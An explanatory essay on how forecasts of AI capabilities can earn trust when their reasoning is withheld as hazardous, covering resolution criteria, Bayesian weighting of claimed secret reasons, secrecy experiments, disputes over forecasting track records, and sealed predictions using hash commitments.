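# How AI capability forecasts can earn trust when their reasoning cannot safely be published

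## What an audience must take on trust when the reasoning is withheld

A capability forecast is a statement of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, usually with a probability. Governments and companies use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for, and would normally judge them, like other expert opinion, by examining the argument. Some forecasters withhold the argument because, they say, publishing it would help other people build the capability sooner or misuse it. Everyone else then has little more than a probability and a date to go on.

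Forecasters who withhold their reasoning can still try to earn trust in several ways. They can seal a prediction, fixing its text now so that others can read it only later. They can build up a scored record of past forecasts, or bet money. They can attempt a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, or let a trusted intermediary read the reasoning and report a verdict. Few people have tried any of these methods on AI forecasts, so much of the evidence on how well they work comes from cryptography, intelligence analysis, earthquake prediction and clinical trials.

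Many people in an online community focused on AI risk claimed to have ideas for building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches humans across most intellectual work) that they thought were too dangerous to publish. In 2022 a participant in the community's forum asked for a software feature that would let them register an idea publicly in encrypted form. Once the prediction came true, its author would release the key so that everybody could see who had made it and give credit. Several replies recommended posting a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, which serves much the same purpose.

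That request concerns credit after the event, but a ministry that must decide this year whether to prepare for something next year cannot wait for the key. Forecasters also ask to be believed in advance. In a later discussion, a commenter who worked with language models professionally wrote that about one more breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI. The commenter had a concrete research plan but would not describe it, and had written down specific predictions and stored them somewhere safe. Readers objected that they could not refute an idea they could not see, and asked for a date by which it would count as having failed. Privately stored predictions may keep their author honest, but nobody else can check them.

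### The parts of a forecast

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a robotics researcher announces an 80% chance that, within 18 months, a robot will be able to cook a meal from a written recipe in a kitchen it has never encountered. She has a technical reason, a training method, and she will not describe it, because she thinks it would serve equally well for machines built to hurt people. (The researcher, the forecast and the method are all invented.)

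Her announcement needs resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. Ordinary wording is too loose. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of asking whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand to London", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. AI questions are especially prone to this problem, and Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* identifies "AGI" itself as a term with too many meanings. Even people who bet on a question can leave its terms unclear. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. When the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly",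 "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two parties had to bring in an arbiter.

So the researcher writes out her criteria. By 30 June 2028, a testing body she names in advance must test one robot in 20 home kitchens, using recipes the body has chosen, and the robot must produce the dish without human help in at least 18 of the kitchens. If nobody runs the test, the forecast counts as false. This rule is harsh on her, but without it she could claim for years that the capability existed but nobody had checked.

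A forecast's criteria matter more when its reasoning is secret, because they are the only public record of what the forecaster meant. Readers can't resolve unclear wording by consulting her argument, as they could if it were published. The criteria can also hint at the secret reasoning. If her method worked only for gas stoves and her criteria specified gas stoves, a rival might wonder why.

The forecast has three layers. The conclusion is the 80% figure, with its date and criteria. The evidence might be unpublished trials in which the robot's error rate fell from one kitchen to the next. The reasoning is the inference from those trials to kitchens that nobody has tried yet. US intelligence analysts must similarly distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, according to *Objectivity*, a summary of standards from the Office of the Director of National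 Intelligence. They must also explain their confidence. The US National Intelligence University traces that duty partly to the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. The parallel with AI forecasts is partial, because an intelligence estimate has readers with security clearance who can see the explanation.

The layers matter because a forecaster can withhold one and publish another, or publish part of one. Suppose the researcher is willing to share everything that doesn't reveal the method: how long earlier milestones in robotics took, how much money is going into the field, and how often confident predictions about household robots have failed. If all this supports a probability of 30%, and the secret reason raises it to 80%, her odds go from 3:7 to 4:1, so the withheld part multiplies them by a little over nine.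 From that figure, the audience can tell how much of the forecast rests on something they cannot see, and publishing it gives away very little of the secret.

### Information hazards

Her worry is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Much of his long catalogue, such as film spoilers, has no bearing on AI forecasts, but three kinds of withheld reason do.

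The withheld reasoning may include a route to a new capability. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a general idea that can be dangerous without a detailed specification because a suitably prepared developer can fill in the rest. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes an AI counterpart, "capability keys", as techniques that draw unexpected capabilities out of a model without substantially more computing power. Such keys are hazardous because they need so little extra computing power. Few readers could act on the reasons for a forecast that rests on an enormous training run, but many could if it rests on a trick that works on existing models.

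Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for specific details that could help an attacker, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A forecaster might expect AI systems to break into a certain type of computer network soon because she knows of a weakness that nobody has repaired. Even if the weakness is already in print somewhere, pointing to it can do damage, because attackers have many possible targets to search and a credible expert who singles one out shortens that search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

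A forecast may also rest on confidential laboratory results. An employee may have seen a model do something that outsiders have not, and may expect more of it soon. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that AI researchers who held results back usually did so to protect intellectual property, and it raised as an open question whether security might also justify delay. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that if competing developers saw the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, they could learn that they are falling behind and be tempted to sacrifice safety to catch up. Keeping such a result quiet protects a company's lead and perhaps the public too, so an outsider cannot tell which the company meant to protect.

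None of this shows that any particular secret is dangerous. Bostrom catalogued possible harms but explicitly did not assess how common or serious they are, and he thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. His definition also covers only true information, so a researcher who calls her reason an information hazard is asserting that the reason is correct, which is what her audience would like to check.

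Withholding the reasoning may not remove the hazard. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it successfully, since they no longer fear wasting their time. A forecast has a similar but weaker effect. If the cooking-robot researcher is well known, every rival laboratory learns from her 80% forecast that an informed person thinks the problem is nearly solved, and from her remark about a training method roughly where to look. The same announcement from an unknown author would probably do no harm, because nobody would act on it. Anything that makes the forecast more credible therefore also makes its conclusion more hazardous, even a zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing about the method.

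Withholding information can also reveal something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that nuclear fission had almost disappeared from Western research publications, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a uranium bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, though people often credit it with starting the Soviet bomb programme. The episode is good evidence that an expert can draw conclusions from a gap in the literature, but weak evidence that this gap influenced the Soviet government. A forecaster who announces that she is withholding a dangerous reason makes the gap much easier to notice than the wartime physicists did.

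The researcher could make her conclusion less specific. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* sketches a similar arrangement, in which AI developers would tell one another only when a model had passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and would set those thresholds high to avoid sharing fine detail. She might likewise refer only to "household robots" and leave out the recipe and the unseen kitchen. But then, as with the restaurant bet, nobody will be able to say in 2028 whether she was right.

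### Five separate claims

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers how a layperson can reasonably believe an expert whose argument they cannot assess. It lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A forecaster who withholds her reasoning removes most of the first kind. Goldman's account still leaves room for justified belief, because a layperson who doesn't know her reasons may have other evidence that they are good.

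Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's signs are the right ones but doubts that outsiders can read them unaided. For example, agreement among experts is informative only if they reached their views independently enough, and judging that takes expertise in the field. In Levy's view, people use the signs to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. If he is right, no technique can make an audience trust a secret argument unless it already trusts something else. A sealed prediction lets the audience rely on a date stamp and some mathematics instead of the forecaster's word, and a confidential review lets it rely on the reviewer. This can still help, since many people who would not take the forecaster's word will accept a date stamp.

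Goldman was writing about experts who disagree in the open. A forecast with hidden reasons brings in two further worries, that its author wrote it after the fact or selected it from a pile. With those added, an audience may need to be shown any of five things:

1. The forecaster made the forecast before anyone knew the outcome.
2. The forecaster did not pick it afterwards from many forecasts.
3. The forecaster is usually accurate on questions of this kind.
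4. The forecaster sincerely believes the probability she gives.
5. The reasoning behind the forecast is sound.

A forecaster who proves one of these five things can easily get credit for all of them. Suppose a robot passes the test in 19 of 20 kitchens in May 2028. The researcher's announcement is dated January 2027, so she made the forecast in advance. That doesn't show her reasoning was sound, because someone who made the same forecast that January by tossing a coin could also prove the date.

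The date also doesn't show how many other forecasts there were. She might have published a second one under another name, giving 80% to the opposite outcome, and quietly dropped it. Even if everyone is honest, when a hundred researchers each announce a secret reason for expecting a breakthrough, some will be right by luck, and those are the ones journalists will call.

Grant that this was her only forecast. One success is still thin evidence of accuracy. Go back to the 30% that the public considerations supported, and suppose the audience began by giving a 20% chance that her secret reason was good (so that the true probability was 80%) and an 80% chance that it was worthless (so that the true probability was 30%). After the robot passes, the chance that her reason was good is

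(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40.

Her credibility has doubled, but on these numbers it is still more likely than not that she had no sound basis for her forecast. A failed forecast would not have settled the matter either, since even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong about one in five of the things she gives an 80% chance. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes many resolved forecasts on similar subjects, because a good record on elections may be little evidence of skill at forecasting robotics.

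Even a long and excellent record would not show that a forecaster is sincere. She may privately believe 40% and say 80% because she is raising money for a robotics company or wants regulators to hurry. A good record makes exaggerating more tempting, because people will believe her. Reputation can also influence whether she speaks at all, a pressure that *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* mentions in connection with sharing newly found capabilities. Making her stake money on the forecast might help show that she means it, but it would not show that she is right, since people lose money on sincere beliefs.

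The soundness of the reasoning is the hardest of the five to establish from outside, because the outcome is a poor guide to it. The robot that passed in May 2028 may have come from another laboratory that used an entirely different method, while the researcher's own method failed. Or her argument may have been excellent even though the robot failed in three kitchens, one more than allowed. If she had published her reasoning, someone might have told her that a group tried the same training method two years earlier and gave it up. A reviewer who reads the argument in confidence can catch some problems like this, but would have to know about that group to catch this one. The reviewer also sees only the trials that the researcher chooses to hand over, so she could pass the review with a valid argument from hand-picked trials while privately expecting the robot to fail.

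## How much weight a claim of secret reasons deserves

Until a reviewer has read the cooking-robot researcher's argument, or the robot has taken its test, her audience knows only that she says she has a reason. Her saying so is evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, the weight of that evidence depends on how much more often people make this claim when they have good reasons than when they don't.

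Suppose the audience starts by giving a 10% chance that her reason is good, which is more sceptical than the 20% in the earlier example. Suppose too that forecasters with good secret reasons say "I have reasons I cannot share" 60% of the time, and that forecasters without them say it 20% of the time. Once she has said it, the chance that her reason is good is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

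An audience might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a forecaster has good reasons. If forecasters with and without good reasons both claimed to have secret reasons 60% of the time, hearing the claim would leave that estimate at 10%. If those with good reasons made the claim 20% of the time and the others 60%, the estimate would fall to just under 4%.

Even in the favourable case, the claim of a secret reason should change the audience's forecast only a little. As before, suppose the true probability that the robot passes is 80% if her reason is good and 30% if it is worthless. If the audience raises its probability that her reason is good from 10% to 25%, its probability that the robot passes rises from 35% to 42.5%. A listener who adopts her 80% is treating the claim of a secret reason as proof that the reason is good.

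These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI forecasters, but incentives give some idea of them. Anyone can claim to have secret reasons, and the claim shields a weak argument from criticism. A forecaster with a strong argument gives up credit by withholding it, so she has some motive to publish unless the hazard is real. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants to be thought well informed and whose audience compares her report with what later happens. Such an expert typically does not want to report exactly what she has observed, and she can credibly convey only part of it. So the prospect of a later check does not by itself make experts candid.

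The forecast itself is also evidence about the forecaster's reliability. *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content* examines, in theory and in experiments, how people use what a source says to judge its reliability. Suppose the researcher had announced 99%. If forecasters with good secret reasons give a figure that extreme one time in fifty, and forecasters without them do so one time in ten, her figure lowers the chance that her reason is good from 25% to about 6%.

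Levy's point that agreement counts only among independent experts applies to secret reasons too. Suppose three researchers in unconnected laboratories each claim a secret reason to expect the robot, and each claim triples the odds that a good reason exists. The probability that one exists then rises from 10% to 75%. If all three heard the same reason from the same person at a conference, it should rise only to about 25%. An outsider usually can't tell whether the claims are independent.

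### Taylor's argument that secrecy shields weak claims

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked on AI risk, argued in her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that people who lack good reasons often claim that their reasons are secret. ("Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive.) She described an organisation that said AGI would probably come within 20 years, that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, and that it kept them secret because they would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

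Most of the essay is about incentives. Predictions that AGI is near attract money and attention. Fear that a rival will build it first gives people a reason to hurry and to discuss strategy in private, where fewer people can object. Taylor thought the claims she had heard in such conversations generally had little support except "scary stories". She didn't mean that everyone involved was consciously lying. In the discussion that followed, she compared these people to the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he admitted it to himself.

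Some readers replied that incentives also bias people towards long timelines. One thought that an equally persuasive essay could prove a bias towards almost any view. Another pointed out that many prominent researchers put AGI far off, partly because they remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier hype. This is a fair objection to concluding from incentives that short timelines are wrong. It does less to defend claims of secret reasons, because these are mostly useful to people who expect AGI soon. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has few dangerous methods to hide.

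One defender of secrecy pointed to the early debate over whether nuclear weapons were possible, which physicists had reason to keep private. Similarly, if somebody expects AGI soon because technology X and technology Y fit together neatly, saying so invites others to combine them. The defender admitted that a forecaster who keeps quiet may not learn that others have already tried the combination and failed. The defender thought private discussion would be more likely to reveal such failures than no discussion, and that public discussion would not obviously do much better.

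Another reply was that it seems unfair to mark down an honest researcher for knowing something, when she may be unable to explain why a topic is dangerous without giving away the dangerous part. The sceptics answered that she could argue from historical or hypothetical cases, or show the material to someone both sides trust. If she refused all of these, they thought, she would deserve to lose reputation. By Bayes' rule, each side is partly right. Her credibility should fall below where it started only if people without good reasons are more likely to act as she does than people with them. That is doubtful if she only withholds a technical detail, but much more plausible if she refuses to argue even in general terms, since someone with a real secret can usually do so.

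The 20-year forecast runs to 2039, but opinion has already moved. One participant who had worried about hype in 2019 wrote six years later that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact and that the boosters had been right about the direction. This counts against reading the essay as evidence for long timelines. It supports the secret reasons less strongly, because people were also making technical arguments for short timelines in public, and Taylor had rejected those too.

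### Publishing the probability and the size of the hidden part

One reader of Taylor's essay proposed a compromise in which a forecaster publishes her probability for each possible date and states what share of the forecast rests on views she won't disclose. The remainder would come from reasoning she can share, such as how often similar predictions have come true.

A forecaster who writes "70% of my reasons are secret" could be referring to the number of arguments or to how much they changed her forecast. Two probabilities are clearer, like the robotics researcher's 30% without her secret reason and 80% with it. A reader who thinks the secret reason has a 25% chance of being good can then calculate a forecast of 42.5%, as above. If she had published only the 80%, a reader who distrusted the secret reason would not have known her forecast without it.

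She could still present the split to her advantage. If she said the public considerations alone gave 60%, her secret would seem to add much less, and the same 80% would look better supported. Other people can check the 60% against the considerations she published, but they can't check the step from 60% to 80%. She may also have counted some of the evidence twice, since her unpublished trials and the published trend in robot performance could both reflect the same improvement in cameras.

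The proposal therefore lets readers discount the hidden part sensibly and gives them dated probabilities to score later, but it gives them no reason to believe the hidden part. It accepts that some drawbacks remain and argues that secrecy has larger ones, because safety researchers would be wrong more often and would duplicate each other's arguments, and outsiders would take the field less seriously. Predicting AI is also so hard that many secret reasons are probably mistaken, and mistaken reasons are less useful to anyone who might misuse them.

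The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* observes that intelligence agencies that restrict their analyses also limit the chances for anyone to find and correct the errors. Those analyses drew on public information, so the parallel with a dangerous technical idea is loose, but secrecy hinders error correction in both cases. An argument deserves more confidence if a hundred hostile readers have failed to break it than if only four colleagues have read it.

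### How people respond to secrecy and to confidence

Audiences sometimes imagine that a secretive party has good reasons. Another participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay gave the Space Shuttle as an example. By that participant's account, the official claim that the Shuttle would save money was implausible, so Soviet planners assumed it had a secret use and built their own copy to be ready.

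Experiments on American foreign policy suggest that the tendency is common. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three of them. In the first, people recommending what to do about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information when they were told it was secret. The second used two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets. The jets were going from Belarus to Peru, according to Roggeveen (2013), in *Want your report to be read and believed?*, and the State Department favoured intervention while the National Security Council opposed it. The experimenters chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants gave the quality of the "secret" information an average of 7.46 and that of the "public" information 6.93, according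 to Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*

The third experiment used a real 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some participants that the memo had been secret and others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and judged the decision based on it to be wiser. Schneier on Security's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013) reproduces part of the researchers' own newspaper account.

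The gap in the second experiment was modest, about half a point on an 11-point scale, and it isn't clear that the participants were being foolish. A reader signing as Dick Heuer objected, in a comment on Richey's article, that nobody had shown classified reports to be less accurate than newspaper ones, so preferring them might be sensible. Readers of Schneier on Security added that officials write public documents partly for show, and that the author of a classified paper can use every public source as well as others. The label was uninformative in the experiment because it was assigned at random, but outside the experiment it may well be informative.

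These defences are harder to apply to an AI forecaster. A government classifies documents under rules, and usually someone other than the person passing on the information has a say, whereas the forecaster alone decides that her reasons are secret. The participants could also read the papers they were rating, but her audience can't read her reasoning. That might make people more suspicious of her, or it might leave them with only the secrecy label to judge by, and these experiments can't show which.

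*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more accepting when the talks involved sensitive information and less accepting when the aim was to avoid criticism at home. If people judge AI forecasters in the same way, a forecaster who wants to avoid criticism has an incentive to say that her information is sensitive.

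Sounding sure of herself will also help her, at least at first. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had participants, nearly all of them students, guess people's weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their answers and unconfident ones 30% sure, and in each group some were always right and others always wrong. In a study with 377 participants, those who never learned the true weights moved their guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, against 60% for an unconfident one, and rated right and wrong advisers as equally accurate.

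Other participants could give up a lottery ticket from their possible winnings to find out how their adviser was doing. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to run the check that would have exposed a bad adviser.

Confidence can hurt an adviser's credibility once people see the adviser's errors. In an earlier study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five guesses. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, 2.23 against 2.84 for those who were unconfident and wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found much the same with witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's account, people believed the confident witness more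 until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else that day, and then they believed the unconfident one more. Confidence may hurt an adviser's ratings more than their influence, though. When Sah and colleagues measured how far participants moved their guesses, errors reduced an adviser's influence, but confident advisers lost no more of it than unconfident ones.

Guessing weights is very different from forecasting AI, and the participants got their feedback within seconds. The audience for a forecast about 2035 has to wait years to learn whether it was right, and until then is in the same position as the people who never learned the answers. Secret reasons may also soften the penalty for being wrong. A second study of accident witnesses, by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, concluded that credibility depends on whether people were justified in their beliefs. A forecaster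 who turns out to be wrong can say that her hidden reasons were good at the time, and nobody can contradict her.

### "Too dangerous to release"

AI companies make a similar claim when they say a model is too dangerous to release, which both warns the public and advertises the product. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for disinformation and spam. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment in how to publish such work and said it was not sure the decision was right.

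OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two young computer scientists had already released their own replica in August. The danger was evidently smaller than many headlines had suggested, and withholding the model had delayed a determined imitator by about six months. This does not prove that OpenAI was insincere. A cautious developer with an untested model might have done the same, and so might one that wanted attention, so the announcement was poor evidence of either motive.

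The suspicion of marketing returned in 2026, when Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that defenders needed time to fix them first. In November it released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available by application to organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

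Outsiders can check more of this than they could of a secret argument. They can test the general version, and when a model finds a real weakness, the software's maker eventually issues a repair that others can inspect. These checks help show whether the model is capable, but not whether a wider release would have done serious harm, and a successful restriction removes the evidence that would answer that question. Lost sales are some evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted attention would prefer not to turn customers away. That evidence is weak if the company lacked the computing power to serve those customers anyway.

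### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

A forecaster who says little about his reasons may cite his past successes instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about AI since the early 2000s. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the forum user Jotto999 (2022) accused him of implying an excellent record that he did not have. Jotto999 argued that forecasts count as a record only if they are registered in advance, clearly worded, expressed as probabilities and numerous enough to rule out luck.

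The evidence was a few remarks by Yudkowsky. He had mocked forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" on when a weak form of AGI would arrive. He had also said that he came off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their old debate about whether AI would improve explosively. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls.

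*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes Yudkowsky's reasons for not stating years and probabilities. He considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", feared that the probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and worried that AGI timelines were bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date well before 2050. The essay replies that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who never tests his intuitions can't know how good they are. It adds that his concern for mental health is hard to reconcile with his habit of telling readers that they are doomed.

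Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, defended Yudkowsky. He argued that Yudkowsky barely had a track record and would not say otherwise, but was claiming to reason better about AI. Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky seemed to be right on this question, because the Metaculus forecasters had moved sharply on the news of Gato, a model that merely combined published techniques. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied" in the essay. One of those forecasters, however, explained that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in a single system. When Gato did so, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. That update is reasonable and would have been hard to predict from general views about AI.

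The debate with Hanson was just as hard to score. Zack Davis, who took part in the discussion, noted that Hanson had expected AI systems to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models had clearly proved this wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been the better guide to the overall pace of AI, but thought he looked wrong on an equally important point. Yudkowsky had taken seriously the idea that a very small team might build an AI that took over the world, and the leading projects had since become billion-dollar efforts. Others disputed this, pointing out how few people had built some of the best models. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors, and the main defender of the small-team view accepted this as evidence against it.

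Neither man had written down in 2008 what would count as winning, so each side could choose the parts of the debate that suited it. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for his early concern with AGI, which he held publicly when few others did, but it is much weaker evidence about his views on particular dates or mechanisms. He later agreed to bets with Christiano and the economist Bryan Caplan, and his critics approved. His worry about readers' mental health would not have prevented him from recording a sealed forecast, which nobody could read until its date had passed. But he also doubted that his intuitions would survive being turned into numbers, and that objection applies equally to sealed and public forecasts.

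## Sealed predictions and how a hash fixes a forecast in advance

Scientists used anagrams to seal their claims centuries before anyone made forecasts about AI. In 1610 Galileo sent an anagram to Prague of a Latin sentence saying that he had seen the highest planet, Saturn, in three parts. (He was seeing its rings.) In 1676 Robert Hooke printed the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed his law of springs, *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". Both men could claim priority later without helping a rival in the meantime.

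An anagram is a poor seal because the same letters may spell more than one message. Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram into a rough Latin line about two moons of Mars. A dishonest astronomer could have published the letters, waited for other people's findings, and then announced whichever solution fitted. The French Academy of Sciences instead accepted sealed envelopes, which fix the wording but must be guarded by somebody trustworthy. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier, sent the Academy a sealed envelope containing work on random processes. He died that June, and the envelope stayed shut until 2000.

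A hash fixes the wording as firmly as an envelope does, and its author can print it in public like an anagram.

### The procedure

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. It turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The only known way to recover the text from the string is to guess texts and hash each one.

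Suppose the cooking-robot researcher decides that announcing her 80% would tell rival laboratories too much. She can seal the forecast as follows.

1. She writes it out in full, with the probability, the date and the resolution criteria, and saves it as a plain text file.
2. Her computer generates a nonce, a string of 128 random bits (32 characters), and she adds it to the text.
3. She computes the hash of the text and nonce together.
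4. She publishes the hash somewhere that fixes the date.
5. After 30 June 2028 she publishes the text and the nonce. Anyone can hash them and check that the result matches.

The format must fix where the text ends and the nonce begins. If a forecaster's text ended "probability 80" and her nonce began with a 3, she could later claim that the text ended "probability 8" and the nonce began with 03, and the hash would still match. A nonce of fixed length prevents this, as does a clear separator. George, a pseudonymous AI worker, built a web service for sealed predictions that hashes the word "sealed", then the nonce, then the claim, with colons between them.

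She also has to keep the text and the nonce safe for 18 months. If she loses the nonce or changes a comma in the text, she can't show that the forecast matches the hash, and if a hacker steals the file, the forecast is no longer secret. Each forecast needs its own nonce. If she used the same nonce for ten forecasts, revealing the first would expose the nonce, and the other nine would have no more protection than if she hadn't used one.

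Cryptographers call this kind of procedure a commitment scheme and require it to be binding and hiding. It is binding if the author cannot find two different pairs of text and nonce that give the same hash. It is hiding if an observer who sees the hash and two candidate texts, one of them real, can do no better than guess which is real. Both definitions assume a limit on computing power. Texts that share a hash must exist, because there are more possible texts than hashes, but finding a pair for SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

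Other people can't check a sealed forecast for ambiguous criteria, as they could with an open one, so any mistake in the wording comes to light only when it is too late to fix.

### Guessing the text

A forecast is much easier to guess than a password, because forecasts on one subject tend to look alike. Suppose someone seals a sentence of the form "Laboratory A will score B on benchmark C by month D" and leaves out the nonce. A rival who wants to read it can list 50 laboratories, 100 benchmarks, 100 possible scores and the next 36 months, which makes

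50 × 100 × 100 × 36 = 18,000,000

candidate texts. At a billion hashes a second, a rate that one good graphics card can exceed, the rival gets through the whole list in about 0.02 seconds. The rival may not know the exact phrasing, but that is only a modest obstacle. With a million different phrasings for each candidate, the search takes five hours.

A 128-bit nonce stops this attack because the rival would have to try each candidate text with every possible nonce, and there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> of them. At a billion hashes a second, checking one candidate text would take around 10<sup>22</sup> years. Even a one-letter message such as "Y" is then safe to seal. The nonce has to come from a proper random generator, because the rival could guess one made from a birthday or a favourite phrase.

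### One hash for twelve election winners

How firmly a published hash binds a forecaster to one prediction depends on the hash function. On 30 November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the next president. To avoid influencing voters, they published only the prediction's hash, computed with MD5, then a popular hash function. CWI, Stevens's research institute in Amsterdam, joined in with *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007), which said the file would stay secret until the day after the election.

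The three researchers had in fact prepared 12 PDF files, each naming a different winner, and all 12 had the same MD5 hash. The names included Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. The researchers started with eight files and added four more as a precaution after the announcement of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, including one for Al Gore. If they had kept quiet, they could have published the file naming the winner after the election and thrown away the rest. They explained the trick because they wanted people to stop using MD5.

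The trick works because MD5 reads a file block by block, updating an internal state as it goes. If two files reach the same state and are identical from there on, they end with the same hash. Stevens and colleagues had found how to compute filler that brings two files with different beginnings to the same state. Eight files took seven of these steps, four to merge them into pairs, two to merge the pairs, and one to merge the remaining two groups. Twelve files took eleven. Each step took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC. The filler sat in a hidden image inside each PDF, and each file contained only one candidate's name, so nobody could tell from a single file that eleven others shared its hash.

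A forecaster who cheats this way has to guess the possible outcomes in advance. John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno had already described a more flexible fraud, which they called the Nostradamus attack. The cheat first builds a large merging structure that leads from a great many starting states to one final hash, and publishes that hash. After the event, the cheat writes an accurate "prediction" and searches for short filler that connects it to any one of the starting states. From there, the prepared path leads to the published hash.

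For a hash of *n* bits, building a structure with 2<sup>*k*</sup> starting states takes roughly 2<sup>(*n*+*k*)/2+2</sup> computations, and finding the link takes about 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. A larger structure makes the link easier to find but takes more computation to build. For SHA-256, the best balance is a *k* of about 84, and finding the link alone then takes about 2<sup>172</sup> computations, which is infeasible. The attack becomes practical only when somebody finds a shortcut for making collisions, as happened with MD5.

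Stevens and colleagues thought that SHA-1, the usual alternative at the time, would most probably fail eventually too. It did in 2017, when Stevens and others at CWI and Google produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. Some older SHA-1 seals are still credible. George quotes a forum post from January 2011 whose author sealed a prediction with SHA-1. To cheat, that author would have had to create two texts with the same hash before posting it, six years before researchers published a collision. Finding a second text that matches an existing hash is much harder, and nobody has done it even for MD5.

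A forecaster sealing a prediction today should choose a hash function for which nobody can currently find collisions, such as SHA-256 or SHA-3. Her audience should also insist on plain text, because a few readable paragraphs and a 32-character nonce leave little room for filler, while a PDF can hide a lot of it.

### Fixing the date

A hash does not show when it was computed. The researcher could compute one in July 2028, after the test, and claim that she had it in January 2027. She therefore needs independent evidence of when it first existed.

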